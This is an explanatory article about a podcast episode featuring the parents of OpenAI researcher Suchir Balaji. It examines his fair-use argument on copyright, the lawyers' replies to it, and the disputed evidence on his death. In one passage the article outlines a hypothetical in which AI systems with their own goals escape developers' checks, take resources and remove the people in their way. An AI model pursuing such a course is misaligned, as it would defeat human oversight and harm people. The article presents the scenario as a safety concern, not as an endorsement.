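# Poornima Ramarao on the For Humanity podcast: Suchir Balaji's case and AI safety

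## The episode and the people in it

"Justice For Suchir," released on 11 April 2025, is episode 63 of *For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast*, a show about the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. The host, John Sherman, interviews Suchir Balaji's parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy. Their son was a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He died in November 2024 at 26, about a month after publicly accusing OpenAI of breaking copyright law. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, but his parents believe he was murdered.

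The episode runs for 1 hour, 19 minutes and 43 seconds, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*. The interview starts at 18:38, which leaves at most 61 minutes for Ramarao and Ramamurthy. No transcript or usable recording has turned up, so the episode's content is known only from the show notes. Long openings are normal on the show. In an episode eleven days later, Sherman took more than 33 minutes to reach the interview. The notes for that episode link to a TED conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Sherman presumably discussed first. The notes for episode 63, the one with Ramarao, have no such link and don't describe the opening.

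### Balaji and his parents

Balaji grew up in Cupertino, California, studied at Berkeley, and joined OpenAI straight from university. In about four years there, he worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that could search the web, and helped gather the data used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024. On 23 October, *The New York Times* ran an interview in which he accused the company of violating copyright, and he set out the legal argument in an essay on his own website. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI and named Balaji as a witness, according to *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025), published in the business magazine *Fortune*. On 26 November, police found him dead of a gunshot wound in his San Francisco apartment. The medical examiner's office called it suicide at once and confirmed that finding in a report that the city released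 on 14 February 2025. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the police found "insufficient evidence" of homicide and closed the case. Sherman's episode came out eight weeks after the medical examiner's report.

Ramarao and Ramamurthy moved from India to the United States in 1997 and both made careers in technology, according to India Currents, a publication for Indian Americans. They doubted the ruling from the start. In December 2024 they hired a forensic pathologist for a private autopsy, and on 29 December Ramarao wrote on X that the autopsy did not confirm the police account. NewsX's *Was Suchir Balaji murdered* reproduces the post, which is under the name Poornima Rao. Sherman's show notes also use that name.

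In January 2025 Ramarao gave an interview of more than an hour to Tucker Carlson, the conservative broadcaster. On January 31 she and her husband sued the San Francisco police to obtain their full report. They had also held a vigil, started a petition and asked for an FBI investigation. Ramarao told India Currents that she wanted a death sentence for the killer and life in prison for whoever gave the order.

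Sherman's guests were experienced interviewees with a settled account of what had happened to their son. The official ruling had not changed by May 2026, when Wang (2026), in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*, reported for a San Francisco television station that the parents' campaign had become a full-time effort.

### Sherman and For Humanity

Sherman used to be a television news reporter. He won a Peabody Award, a major American broadcasting prize, at 29 and later ran a video company called Storyfarm, according to Brockel Press' *John Sherman literally everyone on earth will die that's what he wrote* (2023), an admiring profile by a friend. He started *For Humanity* in October 2023 after he read about the dangers of advanced AI and became frightened. Eighteen months later the show had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers, according to *John Sherman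 Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, a press release from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that was hiring him.

The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* is meant for listeners with no technical background. The podcast is described on its own page as "for regular people" and "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Extinction risk here means the possibility that such a system could end humanity. AI safety is the wider field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them.

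Sherman's first episode introduced two unsolved problems from that field: alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human ones, and interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside it. In September 2026, the public radio station WNMU-FM (2026) broadcast a version of the argument that these problems could lead to extinction. In rough outline, AI companies hand more and more of their own research over to AI, and progress speeds up until safety work cannot keep pace. The developers can no longer check that the systems still share human goals. Systems with goals of their own quietly take control of resources and eventually remove the people who are in the way. The speaker said "we're not there yet" and presented the scenario as where safety researchers think the present course leads.

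Sherman was starker in a talk on a Microsoft campus, where he said humanity possibly had two to ten years left. Philadelphia Magazine's *An A.I. Expert Came to Town* covered the talk. The show's description also includes the range, attributed to "the makers of AI" without a name or a reference.

Sherman is a campaigner and former reporter, and by his own account the podcast was not exactly journalism. For the show's first year, its notes regularly carried the disclaimer "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either", and by October 2024 they also described it as a long public service announcement. The notes to episode 63, like those to most episodes of the period, included requests for monthly donations and for support of Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups that want to halt the development of advanced systems. This background doesn't show how hard he pressed Ramarao and Ramamurthy,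 but it does mean that listeners should not assume he had checked their claims before broadcasting them.

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman about a month after the episode to make extinction risk a topic of everyday conversation. He seems to have held the job only briefly. According to *dirk's Quick takes*, a post on an effective altruism forum, the center fired him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. The post relies on a tweet by Liron Shapira, whose podcast Sherman regularly recommends in his show notes. In early June Sherman announced a new nonprofit of his own, and the notes to that month's episode state that violence is never acceptable.

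### An unusual pair of guests

Most of the people Sherman interviewed in the six months before April 2025 worked on AI or its risks. They included Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture; Max Winga, a safety research engineer; Jad Tarifi, whose company wants to build robots with general intelligence; and Esben Kran of Apart Research, who had tested chatbots for manipulative behavior. In episode 62, the one before "Justice For Suchir", released on 26 March, Sherman talked to Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre was promoting a campaign called Keep The Future Human and its four proposed measures. Sherman asked why the institute was holding on to a cryptocurrency donation of more than $650 million, then asked for $10 million of it to fund media projects that Sherman himself would direct.

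Episode 64, on 22 April, featured Dylan Pothier, a seventh grader who had won awards for his writing and was worried about AI, along with his mother and his teacher.

Ramarao and Ramamurthy fall somewhere between the two. They have careers in technology, but they came on as parents, and their son's public complaint against OpenAI concerned copyright. A ruling on whether a company may copy newspaper articles under fair use (the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission) would not directly affect whether a future machine could escape human control. On subject alone, the episode is an odd fit for a show that describes itself as being solely about the threat of human extinction from AI.

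The episode fits better as a conversation with parents. Sherman had devoted an episode to mothers' views of extinction risk in December 2023 and another to protecting children from AI in January 2025. He and Aguirre also talked about raising children who face such a future. The press release about his new job listed "parental instinct" among the ways to reach people whom policy papers do not reach. A mother and father who had lost their only child, and who connected the loss to an AI company, could hold the attention of listeners who would not sit through an hour on alignment. This is an inference from the run of episodes, and Sherman may simply have thought that the couple deserved a hearing.

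The show has since broadened further beyond extinction. Later episodes in Play Podcasts' *For Humanity* listings include one from August 2025 on demands for openness about OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and others on job losses and on towns that oppose data centers. In March 2026 Sherman publicly debated Winga, by then at the campaign group Control AI, on whether campaigners should lead with extinction or with harms people can already see. The Balaji episode looks like an early case of leading with visible harms, though its notes don't present it that way.

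### The show notes, claim by claim

The description of episode 63 is unsigned, about 240 words long, and identical in both podcast catalogues. It does not contain the word "extinction". Most of it is a short biography of Balaji, which is mostly accurate. It correctly gives his age, his work on GPT-4 and WebGPT, the month he left OpenAI, the date of the *Times* interview, and the date police found him.

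According to the notes, Balaji accused OpenAI of training its models on "proprietary data", which suggests private files or trade secrets. Both *Fortune* articles instead describe an objection to the copying of online content, much of which was under copyright even though anyone could read it. The notes also describe his essay as "cited in ongoing lawsuits against OpenAI", without naming a lawsuit. Garfinkle and Schwartz reported that the *Times* named Balaji himself as a witness. India Currents uses the narrower term "custodian witness", meaning somebody who may hold relevant documents. The writer of the notes may have confused Balaji with his essay.

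The notes state as fact that Balaji left OpenAI "expressing concerns about the company's ethics and the potential harm of AI to humanity", which a reader would take to mean that he resigned in protest. But he made his public case two months after leaving, and nobody Garfinkle and Schwartz interviewed, including his parents, had known that he planned to. He did tell the *Times* that he thought OpenAI would do society more harm than good. The notes' broader phrase about harm to humanity closely follows words Ramarao used about her son on Carlson's show in January.

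The notes also overstate how much is known about what he planned to do next. According to them, he was planning a nonprofit for machine learning and neuroscience. His friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz only that he was working on something new, which might have been a company or a nonprofit and probably had to do with general intelligence.

The writer attributed claims about the death itself more carefully. The suicide ruling was attributed to the authorities, while the alleged second gunshot wound, the other injuries and the doubts about GHB, a sedative, were attributed to the parents or the private autopsy, with verbs such as "suggested" and "questioned". The writer then said plainly that the authorities had reaffirmed their ruling, so anyone who reads to the end will know that the official position is still suicide after a challenge.

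However, the order of events in the notes is muddled. They attach the toxicology results to "the initial autopsy" and place the private autopsy afterwards, as though the family had been responding to a published report. The private autopsy took place in mid-December, two months before the city released the medical examiner's report. Garfinkle and Schwartz's summary of the private findings, drawn from the parents' lawsuit, mentions an unusual bullet path and a bruise on the back of the head but not the second wound. The parents also made the claim of a second wound on at least one other show, in Valuetainment's *There's a second bullet*. The notes also leave out most of the reasons for the official ruling, including that the deadbolt on the apartment's only door was locked and that the gun was Balaji's own.

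The notes' loosest claim is that Elon Musk and Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley, had called for further investigation. Khanna did ask in January 2025 for "a full and transparent investigation", as The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025) reported. Musk's best-known remark was his reply to Ramarao's post of 29 December: "This doesn't seem like a suicide." In January he also shared with his 213 million followers another user's statement that Balaji had been murdered. Those are opinions about the cause of death, not requests for an investigation. Describing them as requests makes Musk sound more measured than he was and obscures his interest in the matter, since he co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, now runs a competitor and has a long feud with Altman. He revived the murder theory in September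 2025, five months after the episode, in what Fortune's *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (2025) treated as a further attack on OpenAI's leadership.

In the last line of the description, the writer says the parents continue "to push for justice and truth", and by this point no longer attributes claims to anyone. Links to Balaji's essay and then the donation pages appear below that line, but there is no link to the medical examiner's report.

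## From a copyright complaint to a warning about AI

On the day of his *New York Times* interview, Balaji posted the essay *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024). He concluded that OpenAI probably could not lawfully train ChatGPT on copyrighted work without permission. He wrote nothing there about extinction, loss of control or safety testing. The idea that he was also warning about a danger to humanity comes mostly from his mother.

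### The four factors

Training a model involves copying its training data, and copying without permission can infringe copyright unless fair use covers it. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji discussed market effect first and then purpose, because he thought those two factors usually matter most.

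Balaji couldn't measure the market effect directly because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Instead he cited research that found traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell about 12% after ChatGPT came out. He also reported that the same researchers found no similar fall at Reddit. He said he wasn't claiming that ChatGPT had trained on Stack Overflow, or that the site's losses were a bad thing. The second harm he described was lost licensing income. OpenAI was already paying some publishers and websites for their data, so a market in training licenses existed, and an owner whose work was used without payment had lost a sale. That argument is partly circular, because the owner is owed a fee only if the law requires a license.

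On the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, Balaji relied on an old distinction between using a work and replacing it. A critic who quotes a novel may hurt its sales, but the review is not a substitute for the novel. His example was a programmer who wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. The programmer can look it up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. The two answers are worded differently, but anyone who has read one no longer needs the other. Balaji thought this kind of substitution caused most of the market harm, and he cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision in which the justices treated substitution as the first factor's central concern.

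He argued briefly that the nature of the work was a factor unlikely to help OpenAI much, because copyright protects most online text to some degree.

### Measuring what the model takes

The amount copied was harder to judge, because models are trained on whole works but reproduce almost nothing word for word. Balaji argued that copyright protects an author's creative choices as well as the exact text, and he tried to measure those choices using information theory.

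The basic quantity is entropy, the average amount of information in a source, measured in bits. For text, it is roughly how hard the next character is to predict. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, put ordinary English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Call the training data X and the model's outputs Y. H(X) and H(Y) are their entropies, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left in the outputs once the training data is fixed. The information they share is

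I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

and Balaji divided this by H(X) to get the shared information as a fraction of the original. H(Y) is impractical to compute, because it would mean averaging over every possible training set. So he assumed that it is at least as large as H(X), which gives a minimum:

shared fraction ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

The more predictable a trained model's output, the higher the score. Balaji estimated scores of 73% to 94% for a few sample ChatGPT replies. Elsewhere in the essay, he used a figure of 0.95 bits per character for English. Using that figure, a reply with 0.26 bits per character scores 1 − 0.26/0.95, or about 73%.

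The number depends heavily on how many bits of information per character English is assumed to have. The same reply scores 57% at 0.6 bits and 80% at 1.3 bits. Balaji called the analysis "pretty rough" and warned that the figure could be too high, because human feedback in the later stages of training makes a chatbot's replies more predictable and may invalidate his assumption about H(Y).

Better measurement also wouldn't stop the formula from counting facts, grammar and stock phrases along with protected expression. A chatbot's list of the months of the year is almost perfectly predictable, so it would score close to 100% even though it takes nobody's creative choices. A score of 94% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of a reply was copied in any sense a court would recognize, though the measure may still be useful for spotting memorized passages.

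Balaji concluded that none of the four factors seemed to favor OpenAI, and that similar arguments applied to many other AI products. In a social media post quoted in PopCulture's *Mom of OpenAI Whistleblower Speaks Out on His Suicide*, he wrote that he didn't want his argument to read as "a critique of ChatGPT or OpenAI per se", and that the issue was much broader than one company.

### The lawyers' replies

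OpenAI says that training on internet material is fair use, "supported by long-standing and widely accepted precedent", as the trade publication Legal Dive quoted it. Several scholars agree, at least with conditions. AI and Copyright's *the rare bug is an existential threat* (2025) describes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies, as closely associated with the view that training is fair use so long as the outputs don't infringe. Lemley has also said that OpenAI will probably have to settle with the *Times* because the newspaper found outputs that were copies. Sag (2024) reached a similar position by different reasoning in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, arguing that training is usually a "non-expressive use" but becomes a problem when a model passes the original expression on to new readers.

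This directly challenges Balaji's programming example. If ChatGPT has learned a fact about arithmetic and explains it in new words, it may draw visitors away from Stack Overflow without taking anything the site's users own. A person who read the site and then wrote a better guide would do the same. Balaji's argument depends on the law counting this competition as harm from copying, and much of the disagreement is about that point.

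Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property attorney, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" who lacked a thorough understanding of the subject. A second lawyer, who spoke anonymously, said Balaji had fundamentally misunderstood the law. However, Dupré, who covered the *Times* interview for the technology site Futurism, reported that Hulbert had also suggested Congress step in. Despite the lawyers' criticism, Balaji's conclusion has expert support. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use*, disputes the industry's claim that a model learns only uncopyrightable information from the works it copies.

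Courts haven't settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, found fair use for Anthropic and Meta in suits by book authors. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the judges disagreed on important points, and Chhabria said copying for AI training would often be illegal. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

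Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog, objected that this confuses a remarkable invention with a transformative use, which in copyright law has to relate back to the original work. Balaji's argument about purpose was similar.

### What he said and what his mother remembers

Balaji told the *Times* more than he put in the essay. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024), he thought chatbots were destroying the commercial viability of the people and businesses whose data had trained them. The reporter, Cade Metz, contrasted him with insiders who had warned about future dangers and wrote that Balaji "believes the threats are more immediate". This is the closest Balaji came on the public record to the subject of Sherman's podcast, and he was describing a different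 concern.

Through small changes, later coverage turned a judgment in the interview about where a technology was heading into an accusation against OpenAI. The New York Times reported that Balaji left the company because he no longer wanted to contribute to technologies he believed "would bring society more harm than benefit". Those are Metz's words, and they describe technologies. Garfinkle and Schwartz's summary made OpenAI itself the source of the harm. NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out* put Metz's phrase in quotation marks and presented it as Balaji's allegation that OpenAI had already brought society more harm than benefit.

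Ramarao describes his concerns more broadly still. In December 2024 she told Business Insider, "He felt AI is a harm to humanity," a remark that PopCulture repeated. On Tucker Carlson's show in January 2025 she called him a martyr and said he believed that AI, "currently without any regulation", was a harm to humanity. That qualification leaves room for AI that does good under better rules, which fits what Balaji told the *Times*. He had entered the field hoping that AI could cure diseases and perhaps stop aging, as Windows Central recounted. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* also quotes him as saying of the copyright problem that "the only way out of all this is regulation".

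According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, Ramarao said her son began to question the ethics of OpenAI's data as the company moved toward profit. She said he hesitated to raise this internally for fear of repercussions, and started thinking about copyright violations after Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. The *Times* dated his change of mind to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. Both accounts could be roughly right if he had doubts for months before discussing them with her.

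Balaji's friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he thought OpenAI cared too much about selling software and spent too little on research. He joked that AGI stood for "adjusted gross income". One friend said he disagreed with the company's approach to building general intelligence, but none of them recalled him objecting to its use of copyrighted work. The closest thing to a fear of AI takeover in their recollections is that they teased him, when he went public, with comparisons to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

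This makes it harder to cite Balaji as someone who worried about extinction from AI. He complained that his employer underfunded research, and his next project probably concerned general intelligence, so he doesn't sound like someone who wanted the work to stop. That isn't decisive, because plenty of people who fear AGI have set out to build a safer version of it. Balaji also kept things from his friends, including his plan to go to the *Times*, so Ramarao may well have heard views that he shared with nobody else. But her word is the only evidence for them, and "a harm to humanity" could mean anything from ruined websites to extinction.

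Others had begun to widen the complaint before Ramarao did. The day after the interview appeared, *Fortune* (2024) covered it alongside the departure of Miles Brundage, an OpenAI policy researcher, as a further reason for concern about the company's culture. By mid-January 2025, Sampath (2025) had written in *What Really Happened to Suchir Balaji?* that Balaji spent his last months warning the world about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Sherman's show notes followed three months later.

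### Does the copyright case bear on extinction?

Whatever Balaji believed, his complaint might still matter to AI safety. The notes don't explain how, and Ramarao doesn't spell it out in other interviews, but her remarks there suggest the following reasoning. Balaji found that OpenAI had taken other people's work unlawfully, which shows how the company behaves when a rule gets in its way. A company that behaves like that shouldn't be trusted with a technology that could harm everyone.

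The word "found" is too strong. Balaji made a legal argument, good lawyers disagree with it, and no court has ruled on it in OpenAI's case. He also said the issue was bigger than any one company, which makes it less useful as evidence about OpenAI in particular. If the whole industry trained on copyrighted text, we can't use the practice to identify the less trustworthy companies. It might still be evidence about the industry, which is what Sherman is complaining about.

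Even if the courts eventually side with Balaji, that alone would not show that OpenAI ignored a limit it knew about. A company can lose in court after relying in good faith on a theory that respected professors hold and that judges have accepted for its competitors. The parents' argument needs something closer to willful infringement, which roughly means that the company knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. The lawyers for the *Times* were looking for evidence of this. In November 2024 they asked the court to include Balaji among the people whose files would be searched, and said he would have "unique and relevant documents" on willfulness, according to Legal Dive. They had already named eight others, including OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The request shows what the lawyers expected to find, but does not establish what Balaji's files contained.

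Balaji's recollection suggests that OpenAI may not have broken the law deliberately. He told the *Times* that when he gathered the data, he thought of the work as research and assumed OpenAI was free to use it. If his superiors thought the same way, the fault was that nobody checked whether the rules for research still applied once the work became a commercial product. For a safety advocate, this is arguably more worrying than deliberate lawbreaking, because it means a company can launch a product without adequate precautions even when it has no bad intentions.

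A company's conduct on copyright can bear on catastrophic risk because outsiders can't easily check what it does inside its laboratories. They have to rely on what it tells them, and its record elsewhere is a reasonable guide to how far they should. People in AI safety make this case without relying on Balaji's. The Future of Life Institute devoted a podcast to Tyler Johnston, whose group, the Midas Project, investigates OpenAI, and to why transparency matters while technical solutions remain out of reach. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote 16,000 words in the *New Yorker* on whether Altman can be trusted, and discussed the article in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Garfinkle and Schwartz noted that, a few months before Balaji spoke out, nine people had told the *Times* about a reckless culture and deteriorating safety protocols at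 OpenAI. Such evidence concerns safety directly, and a copyright dispute adds rather little to it.

The copyright record seems more telling as evidence of a habit of acting first and dealing with the consequences later. In copyright, a company can usually pay for its mistake. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion and carried on. The same habit would be disastrous with a system that nobody could switch off, because the company couldn't correct its mistake afterwards. But executives who will gamble on a lawsuit may be much more careful about a risk that includes their own deaths. Copyright cases can't show whether OpenAI's executives would be.

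The larger gap is that extinction risk doesn't depend on companies being dishonest. While alignment remains unsolved, a firm that licensed every sentence of its training data could still build a system that escapes control. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said of the two companies in September 2026, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," as *Fortune* (2026) reported. The conduct he describes creates the danger directly, whereas Balaji's accusation supports a warning about extinction only with the extra premise that carelessness with authors predicts carelessness with everyone.

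For this reason, the harm to creators and the risk of extinction look like separate concerns, linked by distrust of the same company. They also need different remedies. Paying authors and licensing websites wouldn't reduce extinction risk, and could even favor the richest developers, who can best afford the fees. The strongest connection between the two concerns may be Balaji's idea of substitution, in which a system learns from people's work and then competes with them for the same readers. If that happened across the whole economy, people might lose much of their income and bargaining power, and with it some of their ability to control what AI companies and their systems do. That is a recognizable AI-safety worry, but Balaji never published this extension of his argument.

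Ramarao's later demands mostly concern OpenAI. She told Mac Ghlionn, for a 2025 article in *The Spectator*, that she wanted legislation rather than another hearing. In December 2025 she filed a California ballot initiative seeking oversight of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, according to American Kahani, an Indian American publication. People could support that initiative because they object to the copying of articles, fear that AI could cause human extinction, or suspect that OpenAI was involved in her son's death.

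## What the evidence about Balaji's death supports

How Balaji died doesn't affect whether his criticism of OpenAI is right, but it does affect whether his case supports his parents' warning that speaking out about an AI company can get a person killed. The case supports that warning only if someone killed him because of what he had said or might say later. India Currents reports that his parents believe this happened. If he took his own life, we might still learn something from his case about the strain on people who criticize a powerful employer, but nobody has established why he died.

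### The official ruling

The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner ruled Balaji's death a suicide. American medical examiners classify deaths as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. The classification is a professional judgment, and no court has decided how Balaji died. The office's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025) gives the grounds for the ruling. The city released it on 14 February 2025 with a four-page joint letter from the office and the police.

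The strongest evidence concerns access to the apartment. The building manager, paramedics and police found the only door locked with its deadbolt. The windows were several floors up and opened only about four inches, and the investigator saw no sign of forced entry or a disturbance. The joint letter said key-fob and video records showed nobody else going in, according to Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026). A deadbolt doesn't rule out a killer who had a key, and fob records can miss a visitor who follows a resident through the front entrance. But anyone who argues for homicide has to explain how the killer got in and out, and the family has not publicly shown how.

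The tests on the gun are less useful for telling suicide from homicide. The pistol was registered to Balaji and carried his DNA, a ballistics test matched it to the bullet, and both his hands had gunshot residue. So his gun fired the shot, and the residue is consistent with his having fired it, but his DNA would probably be on his own gun anyway, and residue can settle on anyone close to a shot. Soot around the wound could have helped establish the range, but the examiners saw none and said decomposition might have hidden it.

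The Office of the Chief Medical Examiner dates the purchase of the gun to 4 January 2024, while India Currents quotes an official statement that dates it to January 2023. Either way, Balaji owned the gun well before he left OpenAI. The purchase is therefore weak evidence of his state of mind in November, and he can't have bought the gun in response to any danger he felt after going public.

Officials also mentioned recent searches about brain anatomy on his computer, and the examiners quoted two, for gray matter volume and white matter. If he was planning the neuroscience nonprofit that Sherman's show notes mention, the searches could just as easily have been for that work.

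The time of Balaji's death is uncertain. The official date, 26 November, is the day police found him, but the state of the body indicates he had died earlier. He last texted his mother on 22 November. In Wang's report, Ramarao describes him celebrating his birthday the day before he died, which would put the death on the 22nd. The building's records would have to cover most of the four days from the 22nd to the 26th to rule out a visitor.

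### The parents' case when the episode appeared

By April 2025 the parents' main evidence was a private autopsy by Joseph Cohen, a pathologist they had hired. He thought the bullet's path, downward and slightly to the right, was odd for a self-inflicted shot. He also reported a bruise on the back of the head and argued that it fit a blow struck before the shot. This account comes from *Suchir Balaji and the cost of being an OpenAI whistleblower*, a blog post by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software. The family had not given reporters a copy of the autopsy, so few outsiders could check it.

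Kevin Rooney, a former prosecutor who represented Balaji's parents in their suit for records, said he would not describe the private autopsy as conclusive proof of murder. But he also told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, "We believe that it was a homicide."

The official examiners also found a downward path, so the dispute is mainly about how unusual that is. An unusual angle is evidence of homicide only to the extent that it occurs more often in homicides than in suicides, and even then it has to be weighed against the locked apartment.

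The two sides contradict each other about the bruise. The joint letter says Balaji had no other injuries or bruises. Cohen examined the body later, after it had decomposed and other doctors had already worked on it, and discoloration from decomposition can be hard to tell from bruising. But Ramarao was right to complain to India Currents that the city had not done a full autopsy. The Office of the Chief Medical Examiner labels its examination "partial". Its staff scanned the head and body, recovered the bullet and took samples, but did not do most of the internal examination. A fuller examination might have settled whether there was a bruise.

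The parents' claim of a second gunshot wound also conflicts with the official examination, which included the scan. The examiners found one wound and recovered one bullet. The parents had earlier said their son was shot from behind, but the examiners traced the shot from front to back. A second wound would be among the family's most important pieces of evidence, yet *Fortune*'s summary of their lawsuit does not mention one.

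Ramarao's complaint about the investigation is easier to support. She told India Currents that officials settled on suicide within 40 minutes and "didn't look at anything". The official paperwork doesn't show how long they spent in the apartment, but it does show that examiners released the body the day after police found it, a few hours after starting their examination. The February report drew on more than that first visit, including toxicology results dated 24 December and police tests on the gun. Investigators who decide too early may miss things, and that would be a good reason to review their work, but it wouldn't show whether anyone else had been in the apartment.

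The video evidence is also in dispute. The Free Press Journal's *Final Surveillance Footage Of Tech Whistleblower Suchir Balaji Raises Questions* mentions a lack of security footage from the building's cameras, but the city said video records supported its findings. Both could be true if the footage was incomplete or officers watched recordings that nobody kept. In either case, the family could not fully check what the officers saw.

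According to Futurism, Ramarao also wrote on X that there were "tons of inconsistencies" in the decision and that the family had sent a hair from the apartment for testing. She had previously described the hair as synthetic and covered in blood. No result is publicly known. The test might show that somebody else had been in the apartment, but establishing when would be much harder.

The family's doubts about the sedative GHB seem to point to a real weakness in the toxicology. GHB forms naturally in a body after death, and the city's laboratory reports it in such cases only above 50,000 nanograms per milliliter. Its two approximate readings for Balaji were 67,000 and 54,000. It is hard to be confident that he ingested GHB at all when the results are that close to the cutoff and the body had decomposed. This weakens any suggestion that someone drugged him with it as much as any suggestion that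 he took it himself. The laboratory also found alcohol and amphetamine, but a blood test can't show how or why either entered his body.

The parents' remaining evidence concerned their son's mood. According to The Free Press Journal, the last footage of him shows him collecting a takeout meal and going back to the elevator with his earbuds in. Earlier that evening, he had spoken to his father about a recent holiday and his plans. His family thinks the footage proves he was not suicidal.

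Ramarao's account in the official file is more mixed. She told the investigator that her son had been under significant stress, had quit his job and was looking for another, but that to her knowledge he had never expressed suicidal thoughts. His family knew him well, and their impression is some evidence. But people can hide distress from those closest to them, and an ordinary evening can't rule out suicide. The lack of a note, which SFist (2025) listed among the family's reasons for suspicion, can't rule it out either, because most people who die by suicide don't leave one. The stress Ramarao described doesn't explain the death, and the examiners did not offer an explanation.

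### Suspicion of OpenAI

The suspicion of OpenAI rests largely on timing. Lawyers for *The New York Times* named Balaji as a possible source of documents eight days before police found him dead. But he had already accused the company publicly, and *Fortune*'s reporters noted that he had not revealed any inside information about it. His work files would also have remained at OpenAI after his death. Preventing his testimony could have been a motive, but that is not evidence that anyone acted on it, and no public evidence connects OpenAI or its staff to the death.

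OpenAI said at the time that it was "devastated to learn of this incredibly sad news" (Ma, 2024, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment*). In September 2025, Tucker Carlson told Altman in an interview that he thought Balaji had been murdered. Altman answered that he believed it was suicide and objected that the questions sounded like an accusation. Carlson's opinion isn't evidence against OpenAI, and Altman's can't clear the company because he runs it.

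The politicians who commented were more cautious than Carlson. Ro Khanna asked for an investigation without predicting what it would find, and Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, said she was concerned about the circumstances. Both spoke before the official report came out, when the family was still waiting for basic information.

Elon Musk publicly rejected the suicide ruling. Wang also reports that Musk amplified the family's demands for an independent or FBI investigation, so the description of him in Sherman's show notes is somewhat fairer than his best-known posts would suggest. In 2026 the parents attended the Oakland trial of Musk's case against OpenAI. Ramarao said they wanted to support him and draw attention to their son's case. The alliance with Musk doesn't weaken the parents' evidence, but his feud with OpenAI makes him a poor independent judge of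 it.

### Lawsuits and later reporting

The parents' first lawsuit sought access to records. Rooney told KQED that the city had first called the investigation closed without releasing a report, then said it couldn't release one because the investigation was open. Ramarao saw the delay as a sign of a cover-up. Two weeks after the parents sued, the city released the medical examiner's report and the joint letter. Rooney welcomed some of the information but called the investigation "far from complete" and said the family would seek more material, including the officers' body camera footage. How the suit ended is unclear.

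In September 2025 the parents brought a second case, *Balaji v. Alta Laguna LLC*, against the owner of the apartment building and its manager, Holland Partner Group. WeMoral describes it as a wrongful-death suit with nine claims, seeking at least $1 million. The parents allege that the property manager showed them garage footage, later said the cameras weren't working, and was then fired. They also say the company gave them two days of footage when they had asked for seven.

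If that is true, the family could not have checked the whole period between Balaji's last text and the discovery of his body with the footage they received. A visitor could have appeared in the missing footage, but its absence does not show that there was one, because a landlord can lose or withhold recordings for many reasons, including carelessness and fear of being sued.

In April 2026 Judge Christine Van Aken upheld the owner's demurrer, an objection that a claim is legally inadequate even if the facts alleged are true. She found flaws in six of the nine claims and allowed the parents to rewrite them. A judge doesn't test the evidence at this stage, so the ruling is not evidence of how Balaji died. No later decision in the case is publicly known.

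The most substantial outside check came in January 2026, nine months after Sherman's episode, when *The San Francisco Standard* compared the family's claims with police body-camera footage and the building's entry records. Its reporters also obtained reports by the family's consultants, who included a bloodstain analyst, a firearms specialist and a toxicologist. According to Hoodline, whose article is labeled as AI-assisted, the *Standard* found that the footage and records did not support many of the family's main claims. The blood was mostly in the bathroom, and neither the surveillance footage nor the key-fob data showed anyone else entering the apartment during the critical period.

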